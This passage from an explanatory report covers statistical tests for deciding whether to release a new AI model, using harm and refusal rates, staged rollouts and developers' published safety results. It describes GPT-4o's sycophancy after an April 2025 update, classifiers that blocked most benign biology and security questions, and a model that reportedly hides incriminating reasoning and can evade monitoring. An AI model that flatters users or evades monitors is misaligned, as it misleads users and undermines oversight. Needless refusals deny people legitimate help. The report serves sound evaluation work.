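Choosing among several checkpoints also invalidates the 5% guarantee. If ten checkpoints are all exactly at the refusal margin and their errors are independent, at least one passes 40% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues searched 100 harmful candidates and accepted any that passed, they released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates (the Bonferroni correction) cut this to 3.0%. This correction is appropriate here because each extra candidate gives the developer another chance to release a bad model. In our example,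 correcting for ten checkpoints raises the upper bound on the refusal change from 1.34 to 1.65, so the candidate no longer passes with a margin of 1.5.

### Confirmation sets and reuse

The developer can avoid correcting for the number of checkpoints by choosing one checkpoint on one set of prompts and testing only that checkpoint on another. Any luck that helped it get chosen doesn't carry over, so the second test can use the full 5% level. If the developer splits a fixed set of prompts in half to do this, the final bound lies 2.33 full-set standard errors from the estimate, the same distance as with a Bonferroni correction for five checkpoints. With more than five, splitting gives the tighter bound, although choosing on half the data makes it harder to find the best checkpoint.

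A confirmation set makes the reported result less biased but does not necessarily produce a better model. In Hu and Tang's experiments, choosing a version on half the questions and confirming it on the other half gave a result 1.6 points lower than keeping whichever version scored best, a difference that chance could explain. The bigger problem was that after many rounds on the same 16 questions, reported scores exceeded accuracy on unused questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Testing the first and latest versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

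If the candidate fails and the developer adjusts it and tests again on the same confirmation set, those prompts have helped shape the new version and no longer test it independently. Zhang and colleagues therefore end the attempt after a failure and require new data for the next attempt.

Hamm and Zhang allow limited reuse of a test set if the developer learns only whether each candidate passed. With 20 decisions and at most two acceptances, the pass/fail results can form no more than 21², or 441, different histories, and the test can correct for all of them. For 16 categories and a 95% guarantee, one reusable set needs about 1.6 times as many prompts as a fresh set for a single decision, but it replaces 20 fresh sets. After the second acceptance, the developer has to write new prompts. The formula covers the worst case and would require about 80,000 prompts per category to guarantee every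 category's rate to within 1 point. Engineers also need to read failures to fix a model, but they can't read the ones from the reusable set, so they would need a separate set for debugging.

Refreshing the prompts also makes the comparison with the incumbent fairer. If the incumbent was chosen for release partly because it got lucky on these prompts, its measured harm rate on them is too low, and later candidates look worse by comparison than they are. Collecting prompts that the incumbent failed creates the opposite bias.

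### Learn then Test

A developer may have thousands of options if it can adjust a setting, such as the cutoff at which a safety classifier blocks an answer. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a procedure for searching such a list while guaranteeing several limits at once:

1. List the settings and the limits in advance, for example at most 5% harmful answers and at most 4% refusals of legitimate requests.
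2. For each setting and each limit, use a set of calibration prompts to calculate a p-value, which is small when the measured rate is too low to be plausible if the true rate were above the limit.
3. Keep the largest p-value for each setting, because the setting has to meet every limit.
4. Correct for the number of settings, and keep those that still pass.
5. Choose any of the survivors by any criterion, even one measured on the same prompts.

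At the 5% level, there is at least a 95% chance that every surviving checkpoint meets every limit, so this guarantee holds whichever one the developer chooses in the last step. If none survives, the developer keeps the incumbent.

With 1,000 settings, a Bonferroni correction in step 4 would require p-values below 0.005%. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this. The developer orders the settings beforehand, tests each at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. A bad setting can be accepted only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. Any order is valid if it doesn't depend on the calibration results, but a poor order may stop the search before it reaches a good setting.

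The method makes no assumptions about how the model works, but its guarantee requires correct labels and calibration prompts drawn independently from the same population as future requests. The guarantee therefore does not cover attackers who adapt to the new setting.

In one experiment that resembles the refusal problem, Angelopoulos and colleagues chose two cutoffs for an image classifier, one for rejecting unfamiliar images and one for deciding how many labels to offer. They required the classifier to reject at most 5% of normal images and omit the right label at most 1% of the time, and they allowed a 10% chance of breaking either limit. A version of their method that passes unused error allowance between neighbouring settings broke a limit in 10% of 1,000 random splits of the data, so it was no more cautious than necessary.

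### Pareto Testing

Fixed-sequence testing needs a good order, and opposing limits make one hard to guess. The strictest cutoff is safest for harm but refuses the most legitimate requests, so a sequence that starts there may fail at once. A sequence that starts from the most lenient cutoff may fail on harm. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, learn the order from separate data:

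1. Split the calibration data into two parts.
2. On the first part, measure every setting and discard any that another setting beats on every measure. The rest form the Pareto front.
3. Still on the first part, calculate each remaining setting's largest p-value and put the smallest first.
4. On the second part, test the settings in that order at the full level and stop at the first failure.
5. Among the survivors, pick the best on whatever has no limit, such as running cost.

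The guarantee and assumptions are the same as for Learn then Test, because the second part of the data plays no role in choosing the order. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tried the method on BERT, an older language model, with 6,480 combinations of shortcuts that save computation but reduce accuracy somewhat. Across five text-classification tasks, it found settings that used less computation than those found by the other methods with a guarantee. Simply choosing the setting that used the least computation, among those whose measured loss was within the limit, broke the limit more often than the permitted 10%.

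They also set limits on average accuracy and accuracy in the worst class, which is close to protecting each harm category. When the average limit was strict, it determined the result. As they loosened it, the worst-class limit began to determine the result instead.

### Refusal thresholds and model upgrades

Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MultiRisk*, applied this kind of method to refusals. They scored answers from a small model, Alpaca-7B, for two groups of harms and for the model's uncertainty, and replaced an answer with a stock refusal if any score exceeded its cutoff. In their problem, changing any cutoff improves one measure and worsens another, so all the settings lie on the Pareto front and Pareto Testing cannot eliminate any of them. Their method found better cutoffs than Learn then Test with a Bonferroni correction, which was more conservative.

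The MultiRisk limits, however, hold on average over many possible calibration sets, while Learn then Test gives a stated probability that the chosen setting meets its limits. In this experiment the limits apply only to the refusals that each filter causes, so a developer using the same set-up would have a guarantee against excessive refusals but none on the rate of harmful answers.

Zhang and colleagues apply Learn then Test to model upgrades, where the settings can be blends of the incumbent's and candidate's weights. In one simulation, the full upgrade raised the average score over eight categories by 11.5 points but lowered one category by 6 points, when the largest allowed drop was 1. They chose one of 441 blends on development data and tested it once on fresh data. With 2,048 examples per category, the procedure kept 42% of the average gain and released no harmful blend in 4,000 trials.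 With 128 examples per category, it kept 8.5% of the gain. They designed the simulation so that blending different parts of the model in different proportions would help, and they don't claim that real language models behave this way.

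## Gathering more evidence and releasing in stages

In the invented example, refusals rose by a measured 0.8 points against a margin of 1.0 points, which left the decision open. Testing more legitimate prompts helps if the problem is sampling noise. If the developer doubts its grader, it needs more human labels instead. If its staff disagree about the margin, more testing won't resolve the disagreement.

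### Adding prompts until the candidate passes

Suppose the true rise is exactly 1.0, so the candidate should not pass. It will still pass a single test of 2,000 prompts 5% of the time. If the developer adds another 2,000 prompts after each failure and recalculates the bound from all the data, the chance of a wrong pass grows to 8% by the second check, 13% by the fifth and about 17% by the tenth. With no limit on the number of checks, the candidate is certain to pass eventually, because the measured rise drifts around its true value as data come in and the developer stops only when it has drifted far enough for the candidate to pass.

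Medical researchers face the same temptation when they check a drug trial before it ends. They address it with a group-sequential design, which fixes the number of looks in advance and requires stronger evidence at each than a single test would, so that the total chance of a wrong pass stays at 5%. For five looks, Stuart Pocock's 1977 design places the bound 2.12 standard errors from the estimate each time, instead of the 1.645 used for a single test. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 design starts at 3.92 standard errors and falls to 1.75 by the last look.

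A confidence sequence, an idea that Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced in 1967, doesn't require a fixed number of looks. It is a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with the stated probability, so the developer can look after every prompt and stop whenever it likes. One version for large samples places the one-sided bound this many standard errors from the estimate:

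multiplier = √( 2 × (1 + 1/m) × ln(1 + √(m + 1) / (2α)) )

Here α is the permitted error, 0.05, and m is proportional to the number of prompts. Setting m to 7 at 10,000 prompts makes the multiplier smallest there, at 2.78. The table shows the largest measured rise that would pass the margin of 1.0 under each method:

| Legitimate prompts so far | Ordinary bound | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Confidence sequence |
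|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.46 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.03 |
| 4,000 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 6,000 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| 8,000 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Pocock's design suits a developer that wants a quick answer. A candidate with a true rise of 0.3 has a 50% chance of passing at the first look and a more than 80% chance of passing by the second. Under O'Brien and Fleming's design, the same candidate has only a 4% chance at the first look but a more than 90% chance by the third. The last look in that design is almost as lenient as an ordinary test. The confidence sequence is the strictest at 10,000 prompts because it also limits errors at every later look. The harm test needs no extra allowance if the candidate must pass both tests at the same look.

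The developer has to choose the design before looking at any results. If it has already run an ordinary test at the 5% level and then repeats the test on fresh prompts, a bad candidate gets two chances and passes almost 10% of the time. Requiring 97.5% bounds in both tests would have kept the total at 5%. The developer can always give up on a candidate early, since this can only make a wrong release less likely.

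Giving up may be sensible here. If every true rise was equally plausible before the test, the result of 0.8 implies that after 10,000 prompts the candidate would have about a 35% chance of passing Pocock's last look, a 4% chance of clearly failing and a 61% chance of remaining undecided. A sequential rule therefore needs a default for an undecided last look, which would normally be to keep the incumbent.

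### What more evidence is worth

Under the weighted rule, the developer can calculate whether to wait. At an exchange rate of 40 needless refusals per harmful response, the candidate's net benefit is 0.40 refusals per harmful request, with a standard error of 0.243. Perfect information would tell the developer the true net benefit. It would change the decision only if the candidate were really worse, and its value is the average loss it would prevent:

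value of perfect information = SE × (φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z)))

Here z is the net benefit divided by its standard error, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the share of the curve below z. With z at 1.65, the formula gives the average loss of about 0.005 calculated earlier. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if it loses less than about 1.3% of the expected gain of 0.40. Real evidence is worth even less. For example, another 2,000 prompts of each kind would add only about 0.0006.

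If the candidate would be in service for six months, each day of waiting gives up a day of the expected gain. The longest worthwhile wait depends on the exchange rate:

| Exchange rate | Expected gain from release | Value of perfect information | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.075 | no limit |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 16 days |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.005 | 2 days |
| 60 | 0.80 | 0.0005 | 3 hours |

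At a rate of 20, the two models look equally good, so the only downside of waiting is the price of the tests. Below 20, the current model looks better and stays in service while the developer investigates.

The case for releasing at once depends on the labels being correct. If we use the harm change of −1.0 points estimated from human labels, the net benefit falls to zero and perfect information is worth about 0.11, more than 20 times as much as before. Collecting a few hundred more human labels would be a much better use of resources than running thousands more prompts through the same grader.

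A disputed exchange rate has a similar effect. Suppose the developer thinks that rates of 10 and 50 are equally likely to be right. The net benefit of releasing is −0.20 at a rate of 10 and +0.60 at a rate of 50, so releasing has an average net benefit of 0.20. If the developer could find out which rate was right, it would release only if the rate were 50, and would gain 0.30 on average. Settling the question is therefore worth 0.10. More test prompts can't settle it, so the developer has to go back to the experts and users whose judgements produced the two rates.

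Irreversible harm is another reason to wait. A developer can't withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, and nobody can take back instructions for a weapon once a model has given them. If the developer counts losses from a wrong release ten times as heavily as losses from a wrong hold, perfect information is worth 0.05 and the longest worthwhile wait grows from two days to about three weeks. In the earlier split by severity, if a severe response is as bad as 4,000 refusals, perfect information is worth about 100 refusals per million requests, compared with 5 in the simple version. The incumbent looks better in that case anyway, so the developer loses nothing on average by keeping it while collecting additional severe prompts.

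### Releasing to some users first

A staged release lets the developer gather more evidence without either releasing the candidate to everyone or holding it back entirely. The developer gives the candidate to a random 1% of users, compares them with an equal-sized group who keep the incumbent, and expands to perhaps 10%, 50% and finally everyone if the results remain good. A mistake at the first stage affects only that 1%, and the developer learns from real requests instead of test prompts.

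Refusals show up much sooner than harmful answers. Suppose, as before, that a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones and 50,000 sensitive legitimate ones. If the service handles 100 million requests a day, each 1% group sends a million. The table gives the time needed for an 80% chance of detecting each change with a one-sided test at the 5% level:

| Change per million requests | Incumbent | Candidate | Requests needed in each group | Time at 1% of users |
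|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusals | 1,500 | 1,900 | 130,000 | 3 hours |
| Harmful answers | 60 | 40 | 1.5 million | 1.5 days |
| Severe harmful answers | 0.1 | 0.4 | 34 million | 34 days |

The last row assumes that the models never fail on the same severe prompt. Shared failures would add noise and lengthen the wait. All three times are underestimates, because one person's requests resemble each other and the grader would have to pick out a few dozen harmful answers from a million. A sensible first stage would also last at least a week, since people ask different things at weekends.

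Users also help to find refusals by complaining about them. Within days of Fable 5's launch in June 2026, Valentina Palmiotti, who heads a security research team at IBM, wrote on X that it "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related". SC Media reported her comment along with a similar one from another researcher. But someone who gets useful help with a crime has no reason to report it. A live test can therefore check the refusal estimate quickly, while evidence on severe harm has to come mostly from hard test sets and experts who attack the model.

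The developer should write the rollback rule before the first stage, for the same reasons it fixes the margin early. To allow continuous monitoring, the rule could use a confidence sequence, with the developer returning all users to the incumbent as soon as the lower bound passes the margin of 500 extra refusals per million requests. If the true increase were 1,000 per million, this would typically happen after about three hours. For severe harm, the developer could pause the expansion after one confirmed case while staff check whether the incumbent fails on the same request. The incumbent has to stay ready to run throughout, or the rollback will take days.

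### The GPT-4o rollback

Guardrails detect only the problems they measure. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review.

OpenAI's offline tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each candidate before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. None of the tests required for launch tracked sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious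 users. OpenAI had to choose between the positive test results and the testers' impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B tests were weak evidence because they partly measured what the model had been trained to improve. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B tests used the same kind of rating, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that learns to please raters will do well when similar raters judge it. OpenAI had also tested many of the changes separately. Each looked beneficial, and the company suspects that combining them caused the problem.

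The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the model's behaviour was clearly a problem, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A two-day staged release was too short to limit the damage much, because OpenAI recognised the problem only after the rollout had finished.

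OpenAI then committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned an "alpha" phase for volunteers before some releases, and promised to give its testers' impressions more weight.

The commitment to act on impressions is in tension with a rule fixed in advance, because a determined critic can always find something that feels off. One way to reconcile them is to let testers change a decision from "release" to "undecided". The developer would then have to write a test for whatever bothered the testers before it could proceed. In April 2025, a few hundred prompts in which users sought approval for bad ideas might have been enough for such a test.

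### Launching with stricter safeguards

A developer can also release a model with temporary extra caution. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, whose separate classifiers send suspicious requests to an older model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company blocks some probably benign requests as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It blocked almost all biology requests. Waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

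Unnecessary refusals affect some users much more than others. At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In a small test of Fable 5 published by seconds0, the classifiers blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions (36%), including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The two figures are compatible because most sessions don't involve biology, so a model with a 5% average can still be almost useless to a biology teacher.

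Anthropic tightened the safeguards before loosening them. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. When the model returned on July 1, a new classifier blocked this technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic had found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, so the extra refusals may have prevented little harm.

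For the August update to the biology classifier, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define permitted content and retrained the classifier on them, which cut these blocks by about 85%. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. It again chose a wider cybersecurity margin because the new model was more capable, and kept working to reduce false positives. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked less defensive coding than Fable 5's but more than those of Opus 5, a less capable model.

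Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* tells users of Claude Code to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under the previous safeguards. Part of this reduction comes from a policy change, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code and Fable 5 was not, so the classifier's accuracy may have improved by less than 60%. A developer can separate the two effects by running the new classifier silently on the same traffic as the old one and counting the disagreements on requests that both policies allow.

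### Sending blocked requests to another model

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defends the cautious launch because the practical alternative to using the older model for 5% of requests was using it for 100% of them. This is a good argument about refusals, since a user whose request goes to the older model is no worse off than before. It doesn't address the harmful requests that the new classifiers miss, which now reach a more capable model.

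A fallback also makes needless refusals count for less in a release decision. If a second answer from another model recovers three quarters of what a user loses through a needless refusal, the candidate's 400 extra refusals per million requests do as much harm as 100 would without the fallback. The break-even exchange rate in our example then falls from 20 to 5.

But a poorly chosen fallback can make the combined system give more harmful answers than either model alone. Suppose the developer in our example automatically sent the incumbent every request that the candidate refused. Needless refusals would fall to the 46 prompts that both models refuse, or 2.3%. But if the candidate had refused all 60 of the harmful prompts on which only the incumbent fails, the incumbent would answer them, and the combined system would give harmful answers to 140 of 2,000 prompts, or 7%. A fallback makes sense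 when the second model's answers to the same requests can do less damage, as Anthropic intends with its older models, or when the second model has its own safeguards.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, OpenAI introduced cybersecurity safeguards that block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. It acknowledged that the safeguards cause friction for benign users and let them choose to retry a request on a less capable model, GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI says its coding tool, Codex, will not use this control to switch models without telling the user. Repeated risky requests can also trigger temporary checks on everything a user sends to the stronger models, including requests unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. The tenfold figure doesn't measure how much harmless work the safeguards stop, because a filter could reach it either by recognising attacks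 better or by blocking more of everything.

Later releases loosened the limits only for some users. In August, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards could block legitimate defensive work and offered vetted defenders access without those safeguards. It also trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for approved security professionals. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that the model completed 95% of requests on an internal benchmark that included building exploit chains and bypassing authentication.

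Vetting changes the best setting because it changes the mix of requests. In the earlier signal detection model, with an exchange rate of 40 and 50 legitimate requests for each harmful one, the incumbent should refuse about 3.7% of legitimate requests. If vetting raised the ratio to 500, the best cutoff would refuse 0.7%. The model would answer a larger share of harmful requests, 16% instead of 5%, but it would give fewer harmful answers overall because it would receive far fewer harmful requests. These figures assume that the harm per answer stays the same, but someone using a stolen approved account to access an exploit-writing model could do much more damage than an ordinary user.

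OpenAI still held back a model when it judged these adjustments insufficient. A few days before the August announcement, it delayed Astra because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The delay lasted until September.

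## What AI developers report and how they decide

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish safety results for their main models in documents called system cards or model cards. Outsiders can apply the rules described so far to these results and compare the resulting decisions with what each company did.

### Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with the claude.ai system prompt and without a system prompt. The results without one represent the API, which other companies use to build the model into their products. The table compares Fable 5.1 with its direct predecessor, Fable 5, and with Opus 5, Anthropic's previous release.

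| Comparison | Harm change, in points | Refusal change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| API, against Opus 5 | +1.67 (0.92 to 2.42) | −0.09 |
| API, against Fable 5 | +2.27 (1.51 to 3.03) | −0.01 |
| claude.ai, against Opus 5 | −0.99 (−1.15 to −0.83) | −0.13 (−0.23 to −0.03) |
| claude.ai, against Fable 5 | +0.01 (−0.10 to +0.12) | −0.25 (−0.35 to −0.15) |

The intervals are unpaired because Anthropic's tables give only each model's overall rates. They are calculated on the assumption that Anthropic's ± figures are 95% limits. The API refusal changes have no interval because Anthropic gives none for Fable 5.1's rate of 0%.

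A rule that requires harmful answers to fall would give all three possible outcomes for Fable 5.1, depending on the platform and the incumbent. A developer following it would hold the model back on the API. On claude.ai, the developer would release it if the incumbent were Opus 5. If the incumbent were Fable 5, which is the more natural choice, the outcome would be "undecided" because the two models' harm rates are almost equal. A developer that instead allowed harm to rise by up to 0.2 points would release Fable 5.1 on claude.ai, where refusals clearly fell.

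The API results show the opposite trade-off from the invented example, since Fable 5.1 gives more harmful answers than Opus 5 but refuses fewer legitimate requests. With 50 legitimate requests for each harmful one, Fable 5.1 would avoid about 2.7 needless refusals for each extra harmful answer. On these two rates alone, a developer would prefer it only if they considered a harmful answer less serious than about 2.7 needless refusals. But Fable 5.1 also does better on most tests of ability, which neither rate measures.

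### What the ± figures probably mean

Anthropic does not define ± alongside these tables or say how many prompts it used, but its figures offer some clues. If ± is half the width of an ordinary 95% interval, the number of answers is:

n = p(1 − p) × (1.96 / ±)²

In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time (±14) and Opus 5 did so 69% (±9). The formula gives about 47 conversations for Fable 5.1 and 101 for Opus 5. Anthropic pools results with and without extended thinking for models that offer both, which could explain why one total is about twice the other. In its test on influence operations, Anthropic generates ten conversations from each scenario, so totals of about 50 and 100 are plausible here. If ± were a single standard error, the totals would be 12 and 26, which fit less well.

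The same formula implies that Fable 5's overall harmful-response rate on the API (±0.21) is based on about 26,000 answers, but Fable 5.1's (±0.73) on only about 3,600. The published figures for the disordered eating area of the test imply about 1,700 or 1,800 answers for each model. That area would make up nearly half of Fable 5.1's answers but only 7% of Fable 5's. With 26,000 answers, Fable 5.1's margin of error would have been about ±0.27. Anthropic may have calculated the ±0.73 differently, or the figure may be a mistake.

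This uncertainty does not affect the main API result. Fable 5.1's harm rate is clearly higher than Opus 5's whether the correct figure is 0.27 or 0.73, and even if every ± is a single standard error. The drop in refusals on claude.ai relative to Opus 5 is less certain. If the seven languages in the test are translations of the same requests, and results for the same request have a correlation of 0.3 across languages, the interval for the change widens to −0.30 to +0.04, which includes zero.

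### Why Anthropic accepted the API result

Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, and less of it from questions about disordered eating and targeted violence. Many of the flagged answers refused and then gave related details, as described earlier. Anthropic grades such answers strictly, even when they discourage drug use. Anthropic also says that the claude.ai system prompt largely fixes the problem, and that the tests left out safeguards it uses in production, such as real-time monitoring.

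Anthropic compared the models on the same evaluation, so strict grading could explain the gap only if Fable 5.1 writes more answers that a strict grader flags but a reasonable person would accept. To find out, Anthropic would need people to label a sample of both models' answers. Its internal policy experts read transcripts in each area and judged Fable 5.1 comparable in most areas to Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with looser safeguards. Their summary includes no rates, so outsiders cannot use it to correct the gap for grading errors.

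The system prompt protects only people who use claude.ai. Companies on the API write their own prompts, and Anthropic encourages them to add their own safeguards. For these companies, the relevant figure is between the bare model's 5.33% and the figure with Anthropic's production safeguards, which Anthropic does not report for this test.

Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1's child safety results in long conversations are "within the margin of error" of those of recent models. On the API, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 84% of conversations, compared with 89% for Mythos 5. The difference is not statistically significant, but Fable 5.1's true rate could be almost 12 points lower than Mythos 5's (one-sided 95% bound), so the test does not show that the models are equally safe. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 scored 100%.

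Before launch, Anthropic's experts noticed in testing that the model sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping, so the company added an instruction against this to the claude.ai prompt. The company says the change partly solved the problem. A rule that only releases or holds a checkpoint leaves out the option of changing the prompt. A developer who changes it should test the model with the new prompt as another candidate.

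### What the refusal figures leave out

Anthropic's over-refusal test now produces so few refusals that it can hardly show an improvement. Mythos 5 refused 0.03% of the test's prompts on the API, so a later model could lower that rate by at most 0.03 percentage points. On a separate set of political prompts, Mythos 5 refused 5.1% and Fable 5.1 refused 2.1%, a drop that people who use the model for political writing would probably notice.

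The test also excludes the separate classifiers that block requests in production. Without them, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of the benign prompts on the API. With the classifiers running, the benchmarking company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The group that runs Agents' Last Exam, a set of long agent tasks, reported refusals on about 35% of them. Both benchmarks contain much more science and security than ordinary use does, but a scientist deciding whether to switch to Fable 5 would have learned more from these results than from the 0.01% figure.

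### An exchange rate implied by the system prompt

Anthropic does not state an exchange rate with these results, but its choice of system prompt implies a lower limit for one. On the tests, the claude.ai prompt makes every model safer and more likely to refuse. The last column shows how many refusals the prompt adds for each harmful answer it prevents, assuming 50 legitimate requests for each harmful one:

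| Model | Harm change from the prompt | Refusal change from the prompt | Refusals per harmful answer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | −4.86 | +0.34 | 3.5 |
| Opus 5 | −2.20 | +0.38 | 8.6 |
| Fable 5 | −2.60 | +0.58 | 11 |
| Sonnet 5 | −2.53 | +0.95 | 19 |

If Anthropic chose these prompts for their effect on the two rates, it must consider a harmful answer at least as bad as 19 needless refusals, or it would have given Sonnet 5 a milder prompt. This minimum is close to the break-even rate of 20 in our example only by coincidence, because we invented the mix of 50 to 1. At 500 to 1, the minimum would be about 190. The prompts also serve other purposes, such as keeping the model even-handed on politics, so Anthropic may have tolerated some of the extra refusals as a side effect.

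To find an upper limit, outsiders would need results for a stricter prompt or a more cautious checkpoint that Anthropic tested and rejected. Developers seldom publish results for versions they didn't release, so outsiders see only the trade-offs Anthropic accepted.

### OpenAI's comparisons by category

For its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared the new models with the previous ChatGPT model on hard prompts in each category of disallowed content. It described GPT-5.6 Sol as comparable to the older model except on gore and sexual content, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna as comparable except on gore. "Comparable" meant that OpenAI found no statistically significant difference.

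The test sets seem too small for a "comparable" result to be strong evidence that two models are equally safe. The extremism scores in the table OpenAI published with the update are all 0.906, 0.925 or 0.943, which are 48, 49 and 50 out of 53. The hate scores are 0.965, 0.982 or 1.000, which fits 55, 56 and 57 out of 57. If OpenAI used 53 extremism prompts and scored each once, a new model whose failure rate had risen from 7.5% to 17.5% would still count as comparable about two-thirds of the time. A paired analysis could be somewhat more precise, but a non-inferiority test with any reasonable margin would return "undecided" for a category of this size.

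OpenAI released both models despite the significant differences on gore and sexual content, so a significant result does not automatically block a release there. For sexual content, it applies a separate filter intended to stop graphic erotic text from reaching users. It also adds protections against both kinds of content for users it believes may be under 18. The filter is a sensible reason to accept a worse checkpoint if it works, but comparing checkpoints doesn't test it. The relevant change in harm is the one users would see after filtering, which OpenAI could measure by running both complete systems on the same prompts.

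### A Pareto improvement

OpenAI made a stronger claim about its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model a "Pareto improvement" on handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding unnecessary refusals, meaning that it is better on at least one and worse on neither. If Astra really is better on both, OpenAI needs no exchange rate between them, because every positive exchange rate favours the new model.

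The overview gives no figures for this claim. A model that improves on both measured rates may not have improved on both true rates. If the two measurement errors were independent, a new model identical to the old one would look better on both about a quarter of the time. To support the claim, OpenAI would need the upper bounds of both changes to be below zero. Improvements in the two overall rates could also hide a loss in one category, as they did in the GPT-5.6 update, where gore got worse while most categories were stable.

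The claim covers only these two measures. In the same overview, OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. It could sometimes evade monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI released it anyway, citing better behaviour in its alignment tests and wider monitoring of the model's use of tools. Weighing these against the difficulty of monitoring Astra takes judgement, and no rule for harmful answers and refusals covers it.

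OpenAI also trained Astra so that it can refuse more when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk. This reverses the logic of vetting, since flagged users presumably send a larger share of harmful requests. Such a model has a separate pair of rates for flagged and ordinary users, and readers would need both pairs, along with how often OpenAI flags people by mistake, to judge the overall effect on refusals.

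### The October update and under-18 tests

In October 2026, OpenAI replaced the models in ChatGPT with new versions of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that GPT-6 Luna scored 0.734 on a test of whether the model encourages teenagers to depend on it emotionally, down from 0.927 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The article also reports lower scores on self-harm, gore and erotic content, and its headline says that the new models refuse less.

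If the score is the share of acceptable replies, unacceptable replies rose from 7.3% to 26.6%. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise, because the 95% interval for the difference would exclude zero even with only 30 prompts per model. The rise could still come from a grader that treats the new model's longer answers differently.

Since OpenAI went ahead, it either had no fixed minimum for this score, had one at 0.734 or below, or set the result aside, perhaps because it relied on other protections for teenagers. We can't tell which from the scores alone. Outside testers have found weaknesses in those protections. The Youth AI Safety Institute sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teen mode in August. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The institute's testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts,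 self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. ChatGPT did refuse explicit sexual roleplay in the tests.

The institute updated its assessment on October 7, a day before free users began to receive GPT-6 Luna, so its results don't cover the new model's replies. They are still relevant to the argument that a weaker checkpoint is acceptable because other safeguards are in place. A developer that relies on this argument should include those safeguards in its release test.

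The October update also shows that a result can depend on which older model is used for comparison. 华尔街见闻 reports that both new models did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every level of effort in tests where attackers adapt over several turns. They did slightly worse than OpenAI's own September versions of GPT-6, though the intervals largely overlapped. If OpenAI accepted a small decline like this at each update, the declines could add up even while every version still beat GPT-5.6 Sol.

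### Google's changes without intervals

Google publishes the changes instead of the rates. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), from February, lists five differences from Gemini 3 Pro:

| Test | Change |
|---|---|
| Safety of text answers | +0.10% (non-egregious) |
| Safety across languages | +0.11% (non-egregious) |
| Safety of answers about images | −0.33% |
| Tone of refusals | +0.02% |
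| Unjustified refusals | −0.08% |

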